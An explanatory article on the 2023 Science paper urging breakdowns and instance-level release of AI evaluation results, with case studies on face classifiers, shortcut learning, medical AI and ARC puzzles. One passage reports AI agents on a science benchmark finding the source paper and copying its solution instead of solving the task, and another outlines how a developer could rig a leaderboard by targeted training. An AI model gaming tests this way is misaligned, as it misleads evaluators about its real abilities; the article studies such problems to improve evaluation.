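# "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI": the 2023 Science article by Ryan Burnell, Melanie Mitchell and others

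## What the 2023 Science article argued and proposed

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a three-page article in the journal Science, Ryan Burnell, Wout Schellaert and fourteen colleagues criticised how researchers and companies report tests of artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that average scores hide where a system fails, and that testers rarely release the detailed results that would let others find out. The article appeared online on 13 April 2023 and in print the next day, in Science's Policy Forum, where scientists write for policymakers and each other.

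Burnell, the lead author, worked at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is listed tenth of sixteen authors. Most of the others held university posts, at places including Valencia, Harvard, Stanford and Leeds. Three worked for companies that build AI systems: Jascha Sohl-Dickstein at Google, and Murray Shanahan and Joel Leibo at DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. Ellen Voorhees had retired from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory.

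### From test question to headline score

The article criticises the last step of an evaluation procedure that is much the same across the field. Developers build or train a system to do something, then test it on relevant tasks. Often they use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing and comparing AI systems. Each task consists of instances, which are single questions or examples, such as one photograph to classify. The tester scores the system's output for each instance, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, though a score may also measure speed, the quality of the output or the total reward that a system collected in a game. Finally, the tester combines these scores into an aggregate score, a single number such as percentage accuracy that summarises results over many instances or tasks.

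A test with 1,000 instances yields 1,000 outputs and 1,000 scores, which together are the instance-level results. Readers of a paper that reports the test commonly see only one number.

Burnell and colleagues make two claims about aggregate scores, and different kinds of evidence bear on each. The first is that an aggregate score makes it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. The second is that the instance-level results, which would let other people break down the average, rarely leave the team that ran the test. A field could fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, researchers might report separate results for groups of instances that share a feature but keep the raw results private, or they might post the raw results online and report only the average in their paper.

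### What an average leaves out

The authors acknowledge that aggregate scores show performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare. But they object that these scores discard information about where a system tends to succeed or fail. Their examples are a face classifier that erred far more often on darker-skinned women, an image classifier that relied on backgrounds and watermarks, and a breast-screening system that missed cancers radiologists caught.

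Overall accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on each group of instances, weighted by that group's share of the test. Suppose 95% of the instances are of a common kind and the system gets 94% of those right, but it gets only 40% right on the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is 91.3%. If it had also got 94% of the rare instances right, it would have scored 94%. Its poor performance on the rare instances therefore lowers the total by less than three points, and a reader who saw only the total could not detect it.

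Burnell and colleagues add that an aggregate score depends on the test as well as on the system. In the calculation above, if the tester made the rare kind half of the instances, the same system would score 67% with no change in its abilities. Their own example is the face classifier, whose accuracy would rise sharply on a test that contained only light-skinned faces.

Another problem with averaging across tasks is how to weight them. The authors' example is the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench, a test for language models (systems that produce text). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BIG-bench has 204 tasks, contributed by 450 authors from 132 institutions, ranging from biology and physics problems to logic puzzles and tests for social bias. The public ranking, or leaderboard, reduced each model's results to one overall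 score. In a simple average, a task on understanding sports counts as much as a task on causal reasoning. The authors object that researchers seldom defend this choice or even mention it, though it may be defensible.

Pooling all the instances and taking the percentage correct does not solve the problem, since each task then counts in proportion to its number of questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks, the Boolean expressions task has 250 questions and the causal judgement task has 187. Pooling would give Boolean expressions a third more weight only because it has more questions.

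Some benchmark designers have since moved away from the ordinary average. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a later and harder relative of BIG-bench, uses an adjusted harmonic mean as its main score because ordinary averages can look misleadingly good when a model excels at a few tasks and falters at others. A harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, so low scores lower it sharply. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a harmonic mean of 18. Penalising uneven performance in this way is an improvement if the aim is to rank systems by all-round ability. But two scores of 18 also have a harmonic mean of 18, and a reader who sees only the final number still can't tell which task went wrong. The objection that Burnell and colleagues raise applies to any single number, whatever the formula. The plain average remains the default in well-known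 suites of language tests such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026).

### Why researchers go on averaging

Burnell and colleagues attribute much of the field's reliance on averages to competition. Prestige, and sometimes prize money, goes to whoever beats the best existing score, and picking a winner requires a single number. In a University of Leeds press release, *More transparency needed about merits of AI* (2023), Burnell said that "a fixation on improving aggregate metrics" discourages researchers from questioning their own systems closely.

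The 2023 article does not cover the mathematics of this incentive. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* works out the easiest way to reach the top of a leaderboard that ranks by simple average. A developer lists the tasks by how many points special training could add on each, then trains on those with the largest possible gains until the total gain equals the number of tasks times the gap to the leader. On a ten-task benchmark, a model two points behind needs twenty points in total. It could gain ten on each of two tasks and none on the other eight, so a higher average would be poor evidence that the system is broadly better.

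Much AI research appears at conferences, whose strict page limits and quick turnaround also discourage detailed reporting. A table breaking down the results takes up space that researchers would rather give to their method, which is usually the point of the paper. Burnell and colleagues think this is why AI has paid less attention to experimental design and reporting than psychology or physics.

Their last reason is how researchers make test sets. Researchers commonly collect one very large body of data and split it at random into parts for training, tuning and testing. A random split gives the test set roughly the same make-up as the whole collection, so whatever is scarce in the collection is also scarce in the test set. Because modern systems need so much data, the collections also tend to be poorly curated and to lack labels recording each instance's features, such as the concept it tests.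 Without these labels, researchers can't break down the results by feature.

### The missing results

The article also argues that people outside the original team need the outputs and scores for each instance, because they often have questions the team never asked. They may want to know whether a system treats a minority group worse, whether it is safe in a particular setting, or what sequence of actions led to a robot's result. Burnell and colleagues cite a survey that found full reporting of results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues. Without full results, outsiders must rerun the whole evaluation or trust the published number. Rerunning it becomes more expensive as systems and benchmarks grow. In a July summary of the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Burnell (2023) added that many companies were limiting access to their most advanced models, which may prevent outsiders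 from rerunning an evaluation even if they can afford to.

According to the article, researchers do not post the files because cleaning, documenting and maintaining them takes work that brings no credit. Many also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish a follow-up analysis before they do.

### The four guidelines

The proposals sit in a box in the middle of the article. In substance they are these:

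1. Report performance separately for features of the problem that affect it, or that somebody has good reason to think affect it. Explain any decision to average, and describe the analyses that explored how the system performed.
2. Build each benchmark to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically from instance to instance, and annotate the instances so that others can produce breakdowns.
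3. Release every recorded result for every system on every instance. This covers success or failure, response time, accumulated reward and the trace (the recorded sequence of steps a system took on an instance), in part or in full. Where researchers ran a test several times on different splits of the data, or while tuning a system's settings, they should ideally give the results of each run.
4. Release information about each test instance too, including the correct label and all annotated features.

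The four recommendations depend on one another. Breaking down results in a paper requires annotated test instances and a benchmark that contains the relevant cases. If every test image shows daylight, no analysis will reveal how a system handles night driving. Burnell and colleagues point out that instance-level results are useful even without annotations, because other researchers can label the instances later, provided they can obtain the test data. Without the questions, an outsider has only a column of ones and zeros, which is enough to count errors or see whether two systems fail on the same items, but not to learn what those items have in common.

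This makes releasing results and questions together look like the most robust part of the package, since it still helps if the original team chose the wrong breakdown or none. It also has a drawback that the April article does not mention. Questions on the open internet can end up in the next system's training data, which is known as contamination, and a system that has already seen the answers may score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published a month before the article, OpenAI disclosed that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data and that it had therefore left the benchmark out of its reported results. In the July summary, Burnell gave contamination as one reason benchmarks were going out of date so fast, but did not connect it with the request to publish test questions.

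### Who should do what

People tend not to follow guidelines like these without a reason to, and much of the article's last page concerns incentives. The authors ask researchers to report breakdowns wherever possible, and reviewers and editors to request them when they are missing. Conferences could relax their page limits. Journals and conferences could add instance-level results to their reporting rules, and each set of results could have its own identifier so that its producers get a citation whenever others use it. Funding agencies could require grant recipients to release these results.

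The requests to companies are softer. The authors recommend that private organisations consider guidelines on breakdowns and averaging, and say they could be encouraged to share instance-level results whenever they release a preprint or press release about a system's performance. They also say policymakers should consider breakdowns when writing safety standards. Their one concrete example is MINIMAR, a proposed standard for the minimum information that developers of medical AI should report. Its drafters could amend it to include breakdowns and an explanation of how developers averaged their results.

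Burnell and colleagues were encouraged by the spread of "model cards" in industry. Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced these in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released system and describes its intended uses and measured performance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues already wanted results broken down by demographic group, and by combinations such as age and race. They cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender in 1998, but noted that few test sets yet had the labels for such breakdowns. The Science article extends the breakdowns to any feature of a problem, not chiefly the features of people, and also calls for the raw results, which the model-card template does not include.

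### What the authors concede

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that annotation is laborious. Breakdowns of results take space, though they can go in supplementary files. Deciding which features matter takes expertise, and in some areas it may also take considerable new research.

Burnell and colleagues also warn that dividing data into small groups can produce findings that are accidents of the division. The article gives this warning only a sentence or two, and it deserves more. On 250 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score within about 2.5 points of that figure. If the test is split into ten groups of 25, the typical error within a group rises to 8 points, so one group at 68% and another at 92% may differ by luck alone. False alarms also become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. With twenty independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the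 chance of at least one is about 64%. The article proposes the standard remedies, which are to use more instances and more varied ones, correct statistically for the number of comparisons, and choose features before looking at the results. The authors also suggest using statistical models to search the results for features that predict failure. This is sensible but in tension with choosing features in advance, and any pattern found this way needs to be confirmed on new instances.

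The authors accept that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent the release of instance-level results, but they think such cases are the minority. They point out that psychology and medicine have made progress despite harder privacy problems, and that the developers of HELM, a language-model benchmark, released the results on every instance. They say the effort put into a detailed analysis should be proportionate to the harm a failure could do, and they don't claim that one format suits every test.

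The article is less convincing when it describes more detailed reporting as a "win-win" for developers and the wider community in most areas of AI. Developers would learn where their systems are weak, but they can learn that from a private analysis, and the article itself lists fear of exposure among the reasons for withholding results.

### First reactions, and the bar exam

Burnell was franker about this in an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat. Companies such as OpenAI, Burnell said, were turning from scientific research to product development and believed they had to keep the details of their models secret to stay competitive. Burnell added, "And honestly, I don't think they are wrong about that." But Burnell worried that such companies would have a strong incentive to play down failures and pick the results that flatter their products. Burnell wanted independent groups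 to have access to the systems and thought regulation was probably part of the answer. Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in a Santa Fe Institute news item, saying that new publication rules were only a start because so much AI development happens in industry, where journals have little influence. Mitchell mentioned the discussion about requiring tests and then approval, as the FDA does for medical products, and said this was perhaps "the next step" for machine learning products.

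Burnell's example for VentureBeat was GPT-4's well-known result from that spring on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 passed with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI's report gives the total score, 298 out of 400, but doesn't list the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Burnell argued that one might not want to rely on GPT-4 for important or common legal matters if it had failed on them, and the percentile doesn't show whether it had.

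OpenAI's report does give separate results for about thirty exams, including poor ones (GPT-4 came between the 8th and 22nd percentile in Advanced Placement English Literature), and the company released software that others could use to run tests and inspect individual answers. But the report lacked detail within the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, supplied a little of it. Half of the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays. Compared with people who sat the exam in July, GPT-4 came at about the 86th percentile on multiple choice and the 48th on the essays. The total hides this gap, which matters because lawyers write so much. Martínez also put the overall result at the 68th percentile, not the 90th, though that correction has nothing to do with averaging. The higher figure fits the February sitting, when most candidates are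 retaking an exam they have failed. Even with all of GPT-4's answers, readers would have needed a proper account of how OpenAI calculated the percentile to find that mistake.

### Mitchell's separate argument of July 2023

Three months after the joint article, Science published a piece by Mitchell alone, *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023), which addressed a different question. Mitchell questioned the claim, recently endorsed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that machines were close to human-level intelligence or beyond it. Much of the evidence for this claim was high scores on exams and benchmarks, and Mitchell gave three reasons to doubt them.

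The first problem was contamination. OpenAI had searched GPT-4's training data for copies of the test questions, but its method missed near-copies, and critics had found that on one coding benchmark GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021, its training cutoff, than on later ones. The second was fragility. ChatGPT had answered a business-school exam question to the professor's full satisfaction, but when Mitchell wrote another question on exactly the same concept, it gave an incoherent reply. Third, some benchmarks had flaws that let a system find the right answer for the wrong reason. In one reasoning test, answer choices that contained the word "not" were more likely to be correct.

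These doubts are mostly about the individual scores, not the average. In instance-level results, a memorised answer earns the same 1 as one reached through understanding. The article's April proposals would still help with some of these problems. Critics found the coding problem by splitting results by publication date, which is the kind of breakdown the article describes, and fragility shows up when a benchmark varies its questions systematically. Mitchell's own proposals went further. She suggested open-source models, so that outsiders can know how developers trained them, and experiments designed with cognitive scientists, who have long tested children and animals without being able to take their answers at face value.

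The April article contains none of the July piece's scepticism about humanlike intelligence. Its authors take no position on whether machines understand anything, or on existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two of them, Burden and José Hernández-Orallo, had posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such dangers, but they and their co-authors discuss the risks of systems already in use, in cars and hospitals. The four guidelines don't depend on whether human-level AI is imminent or a fantasy.

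Mitchell has maintained both lines of argument as AI systems have improved. In a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, Mitchell advised a researcher whose model scores 88% to look at the other 12%. Mitchell also identified a broader problem in the talk, which was written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. This was a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell acknowledged AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but repeated that benchmark accuracy does not show whether a system can cope with simple variations on the questions.

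## Cases in which an average score hid a failure

Burnell and colleagues summarize each of their three main cases in only a few sentences. The original studies are more complicated than those summaries and support different parts of the proposal.

### The face classifier

The figures that Burnell and colleagues give for an unnamed face classifier are those for Face++, a commercial service from a Chinese company. Buolamwini and Gebru tested it in April and May 2017, along with rival services from Microsoft and IBM, for *Gender Shades* (2018). Each service labeled the face in a photograph as male or female. None of the companies reported accuracy on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

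Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the people in two existing test sets by skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience and 4.4% (about 22 women) of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures. Because there were so few, they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, some in parts of the world where most people have dark skin and others where most have light skin. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

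| Service | Overall accuracy | Error, darker women | Error, darker men | Error, lighter women | Error, lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Breaking down Face++'s results by both skin type and gender shows that it did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and that its errors on darker faces were concentrated among women. A breakdown by skin type alone would have been misleading, because the error rates of 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones would have suggested that Face++ handled dark skin badly in general.

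Photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included both skin types. Face++ still misclassified the gender of 36.0% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru were cautious about the cause, since dark skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman that were scarce in the companies' training data. Their test also allowed only two genders, which the annotators inferred from names, titles and appearance. Official portraits are easy to classify, so the services might well have done worse on everyday photographs.

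Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. When researchers repeated the audit in August 2018, the accuracy gap between Face++'s best and worst groups had shrunk from about 34 points to under 4, so the failure was largely fixable once somebody had measured it.

### The same classifier on a different mix of faces

The overall accuracy of Face++ depends heavily on the make-up of the test. Its error rate is 34.5% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. On a hypothetical test containing only these two groups in equal numbers, its accuracy would be 82.35%. If darker-skinned women made up only 10% of the test, the error rate would be 0.10 × 34.5 + 0.90 × 0.8 = 4.17%, and accuracy would be 95.83%, even though the classifier would still get more than a third of the darker-skinned women wrong.

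Ten per cent is more than either of the older test sets contained. Applying the Face++ error rates for all four groups to the mix of people in IJB-A gives an accuracy of about 96.7%, which a company could have quoted honestly. The same calculation for the parliamentarians gives 90.8%, slightly above the published 90.0%, so the difference in mix alone raises accuracy by about six points. Real accuracy on IJB-A would probably have been lower than 96.7%, because its photographs vary much more in pose and lighting.

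### Horses and watermarks

No table of results by group would have revealed the image classifier's failure at the time. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network. Both had excellent accuracy on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

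To see what the systems were responding to, the researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards from the classifier's score for a category, dividing that score among the pixels. A heatmap then shows which parts of the picture contributed most to the score. In one horse photograph, these were the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were mostly in the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source.

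About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers relied on the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures sharply lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

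Checking heatmaps by hand is slow, so the researchers also wrote a procedure that groups similar ones automatically. It found four strategies for recognising horses: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles or other riding scenery. Since one of the four does use the horse, Burnell and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the system had not really learned to identify horses. The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked like the sounder system. The network needed square images, so the software padded the edges of each picture. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they checked the heatmaps by hand.

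Releasing a score for each photograph would not have been enough to uncover either shortcut. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags, so the system was marked correct when it recognised a horse by its tag. An outsider with both the photographs and the scores could have compared results for tagged and untagged horses, but only after thinking to look for tags. This case supports giving outsiders access to the system and its test data more than it supports including any particular table in a paper.

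A similar problem has appeared more recently in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports shortcuts in 331 of the 494 agent traces examined from the Frontier Science benchmark. In most of these, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did this. A pass looks the same whether the agent solved the problem or found the answer, so the traces recommended in the 2023 article are valuable here.

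### Cancers that six radiologists caught

McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a system on mammograms (breast X-rays) from the UK and the USA. Compared with doctors' original decisions, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points on the American data and 1.2 on the British, and missed cancers by 9.4 and 2.7 points respectively. The American data was enriched, meaning it contained a larger share of cancers than ordinary screening would.

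In a separate comparison, the system outperformed each of six radiologists. They were scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen woman without it. The system beat the average radiologist by 11.5 points. But it missed some cancers that all six radiologists caught, and McKinney and colleagues found no clear pattern in these errors. They also showed a cancer that the system caught and all six radiologists missed.

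The overall score in this study concealed how far the system's mistakes overlapped with the doctors', which matters to a hospital deciding whether to use both. Suppose a system and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers. If they miss the same ones, together they still miss 20%, but if their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. The hospital can't tell which situation it is in from the two averages, but it can from the results for each mammogram. Unlike the face study, this one did not identify a group of people for whom the system worked badly. It is also weaker evidence of a systematic blind spot, because imperfect readers will sometimes disagree in this way by chance.

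### A health chatbot in 2026

In a recent study of a consumer product, breaking down the results qualified the headline score, and one of the breakdowns had to be divided further. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch by OpenAI in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient stories. The researchers submitted each one 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

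Half of the stories had a single correct answer, and ChatGPT Health was right on these 66.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.0% for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% for those who should see one within two days, but 35.2% for patients who could safely stay at home and 48.4% for emergencies. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department.

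The detailed tables that Ramaswamy and colleagues published show that the 64 responses came from just two scenarios, so this result does not show that the product misses half of all emergencies. In one scenario, a 36-year-old man or woman had an asthma attack that was getting worse despite an inhaler, and ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 5 of 32. The researchers separately tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses.

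Pooling all six scenarios gives a miss rate of 17% instead of 52%. Neither figure estimates how often the product would fail real patients, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers included, just as the score for Face++ depended on the mix of faces. The best-supported finding, narrower but still alarming, is that ChatGPT Health nearly always told the patient with this asthma attack to wait. The 32 responses are to variations on one patient's story, so they are much weaker evidence about asthma in general than responses to 32 different patients would be.

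### Small groups and many comparisons

Chance affects a small group's score more than a large group's. If a system's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent instances, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured score) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy, this is about 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 instances and 4.2 points for 50.

Sampling error is too small to explain the main result in *Gender Shades*. The test contained about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error on their 34.5% error rate is about 3 points, a small fraction of the gap between the groups. With the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, it would have been about 10 points. Some results from the South African check are less certain. Face++ made no mistakes there on lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them, and a system with a true error rate of 10%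 would make no mistakes on 27 faces about 6% of the time.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of its responses overall and in 8.0% (4 of 50) of its responses to high-risk questions. Even if all 50 were independent, the true rate for high-risk questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, so the breakdown does not show that the model is worse on them.

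Correcting for the number of comparisons, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, reduces false alarms but leaves some real weaknesses unreported. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For twenty comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm drops from 64% to about 5%. But suppose a system is 90% accurate overall and each group has 50 instances. A group's score then has to fall to about 77% to count as a significant departure, compared with roughly 82% without the correction. More data avoids this trade-off, particularly if the designers deliberately add rare cases, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

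Ramaswamy and colleagues followed the advice on comparisons by specifying eight tests in advance, covering race, gender, played-down symptoms and trouble getting care, and applying the somewhat less severe Holm–Bonferroni correction. Only one effect remained significant after the correction. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when family or friends played down the symptoms and 3.3% when they did not. The study found no significant effect of race or gender, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

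Naming features in advance would not have helped with the horse pictures, because nobody suspected the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the pattern by exploring, then tested it by removing the tag from some pictures and adding it to others. For an unexpected finding, such a test is a better safeguard than a correction formula, though it requires access to the system.

### How common such failures are

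These cases show that a respectable average can hide a serious failure, including in products sold to the public, but they don't show how often this happens. Burnell and colleagues chose their examples to make a point, and researchers who break down a score and find nothing remarkable have less reason to write about it. Estimating the frequency would require applying the same analysis to a sample of systems chosen without regard to the outcome.

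*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a similar count for compressed models only. Developers often compress a language model to run it on cheaper hardware, then check that its accuracy has held up. Among 1,707 public evaluations of compressed models, 145 had exactly the same accuracy as the original model, but in 128 of those the compressed model got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a short test, and a changed answer is not necessarily worse. But a user who relied on any of the 34 answers that went wrong could not have learned of the change from the score.

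## What tests analysed answer by answer have shown

Burnell and colleagues use a study that Mitchell co-wrote the year before to illustrate the value of breaking down results. They report that AI systems did much worse on spatial puzzles about a "boundary" than on puzzles about "top" or "bottom", and say this suggests that boundary is a harder concept for systems to learn, though the study itself is more tentative.

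Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, argued that a system understands a concept only if it can use that concept in varied contexts, so testers should write many different problems around each concept. They did this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule transforms the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

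Odouard and Mitchell tested a single program, the runner-up in a public ARC contest, which had solved 19% of the contest's hidden puzzles. It solved 29% of their top-and-bottom puzzles (4 of 14) and 8% of their boundary puzzles (1 of 12). With so few puzzles, a program equally good at both concepts would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five. Odouard and Mitchell offered the figures only to illustrate their method, and the Science article should not have drawn a conclusion about "systems" from them.

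Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the method. RAVEN is a collection of computer-generated puzzles modelled on an IQ test, in which the solver picks the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Two neural networks scored 73% and 89% on 10,000 ordinary RAVEN problems. Odouard and Mitchell then wrote 210 problems about sameness and 80 about progression, using attributes such as shape, size and position in unfamiliar ways. The weaker network solved 49% of the sameness problems and 44% of the progression problems, and the stronger one solved 62% and 68%. These drops are too large to be luck. The ordinary test could not have revealed them, because its problems came from the same generator as the training data.

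### Right answers from the wrong rule

Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell turned the idea into a full test in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). It has 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks for each concept and three test grids for each task, or 480 grids in all. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave these grids to three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They asked each model for the finished grid and for the rule it had used, in plain language. They then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the examples, and wrong rules.

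One task shows a row of coloured stripes, and the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. The models received each grid as numbers, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the correct grid, but it ignored the stripes' positions.

The results below are for models that received the grids as text and could run Python code. The last three columns cover correct grids only.

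| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Humans | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

On accuracy alone, o3 slightly outperforms people. But more than a quarter of its correct grids came with an unintended rule, compared with 7% for humans. Mitchell usually says that the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and humans about 90%. The human figure leaves out answers that the team could not classify because the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 74.0%, only slightly above o3's 72.7%. That is unlikely, but the true human figure could well be below 90%. People also saw colours instead of digits,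 so they could not exploit the number codes, and nobody has tested whether they would.

A model may not have followed the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and for text input 92% to 98% did. This makes the rules informative, though a model could also work out a grid some other way and then describe it accurately.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often understood the puzzle but misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

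### What a record of answers leaves out

These findings show a limit of the 2023 proposal. A file of instance-level results would record a 1 both for Claude's middle stripe and for the answer of a person who understood the task. Including the output grids would not distinguish the two, because the grids are identical. The traces that Burnell and colleagues request help when a shortcut leaves visible steps. But Beger and colleagues learned about the rules by asking the models an extra question, and no release of existing results would have contained the replies.

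Mitchell made the general case in the NeurIPS lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, with the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of sight. The horse was reading people's faces. A complete log of Hans's correct answers would have supported the wrong conclusion, and it took a control experiment to correct it. Mitchell complained that studies of AI rarely check four things:

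- consistency, or whether a system gives the same answer when asked again;
- robustness, or whether it copes with changes that would not trouble a person;
- generalization, or whether it does as well on other tests of the same ability;
- mechanism, or how it gets its answers.

The ConceptARC team checked consistency by running 48 of the test grids three times. Each model's total score hardly changed, but Claude was right all three times or wrong all three times on only 52% of the grids, compared with 81% for o3. Answer-by-answer results from a single run therefore partly reflect chance. The Science article's request for separate results from each run ought to also cover plain repeats like these.

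To test robustness, the team replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@" and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from about 23% to 15% on its harder successor. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles had made the model's skill depend on the usual digits. The experiment was preliminary, but it does not rely on the model's account of itself.

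### Results on newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five newer models on 400 ARC tasks. Besides completing the usual grid, each model had to use the task's rule in five other ways: write a program for it, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids. The five models passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model.

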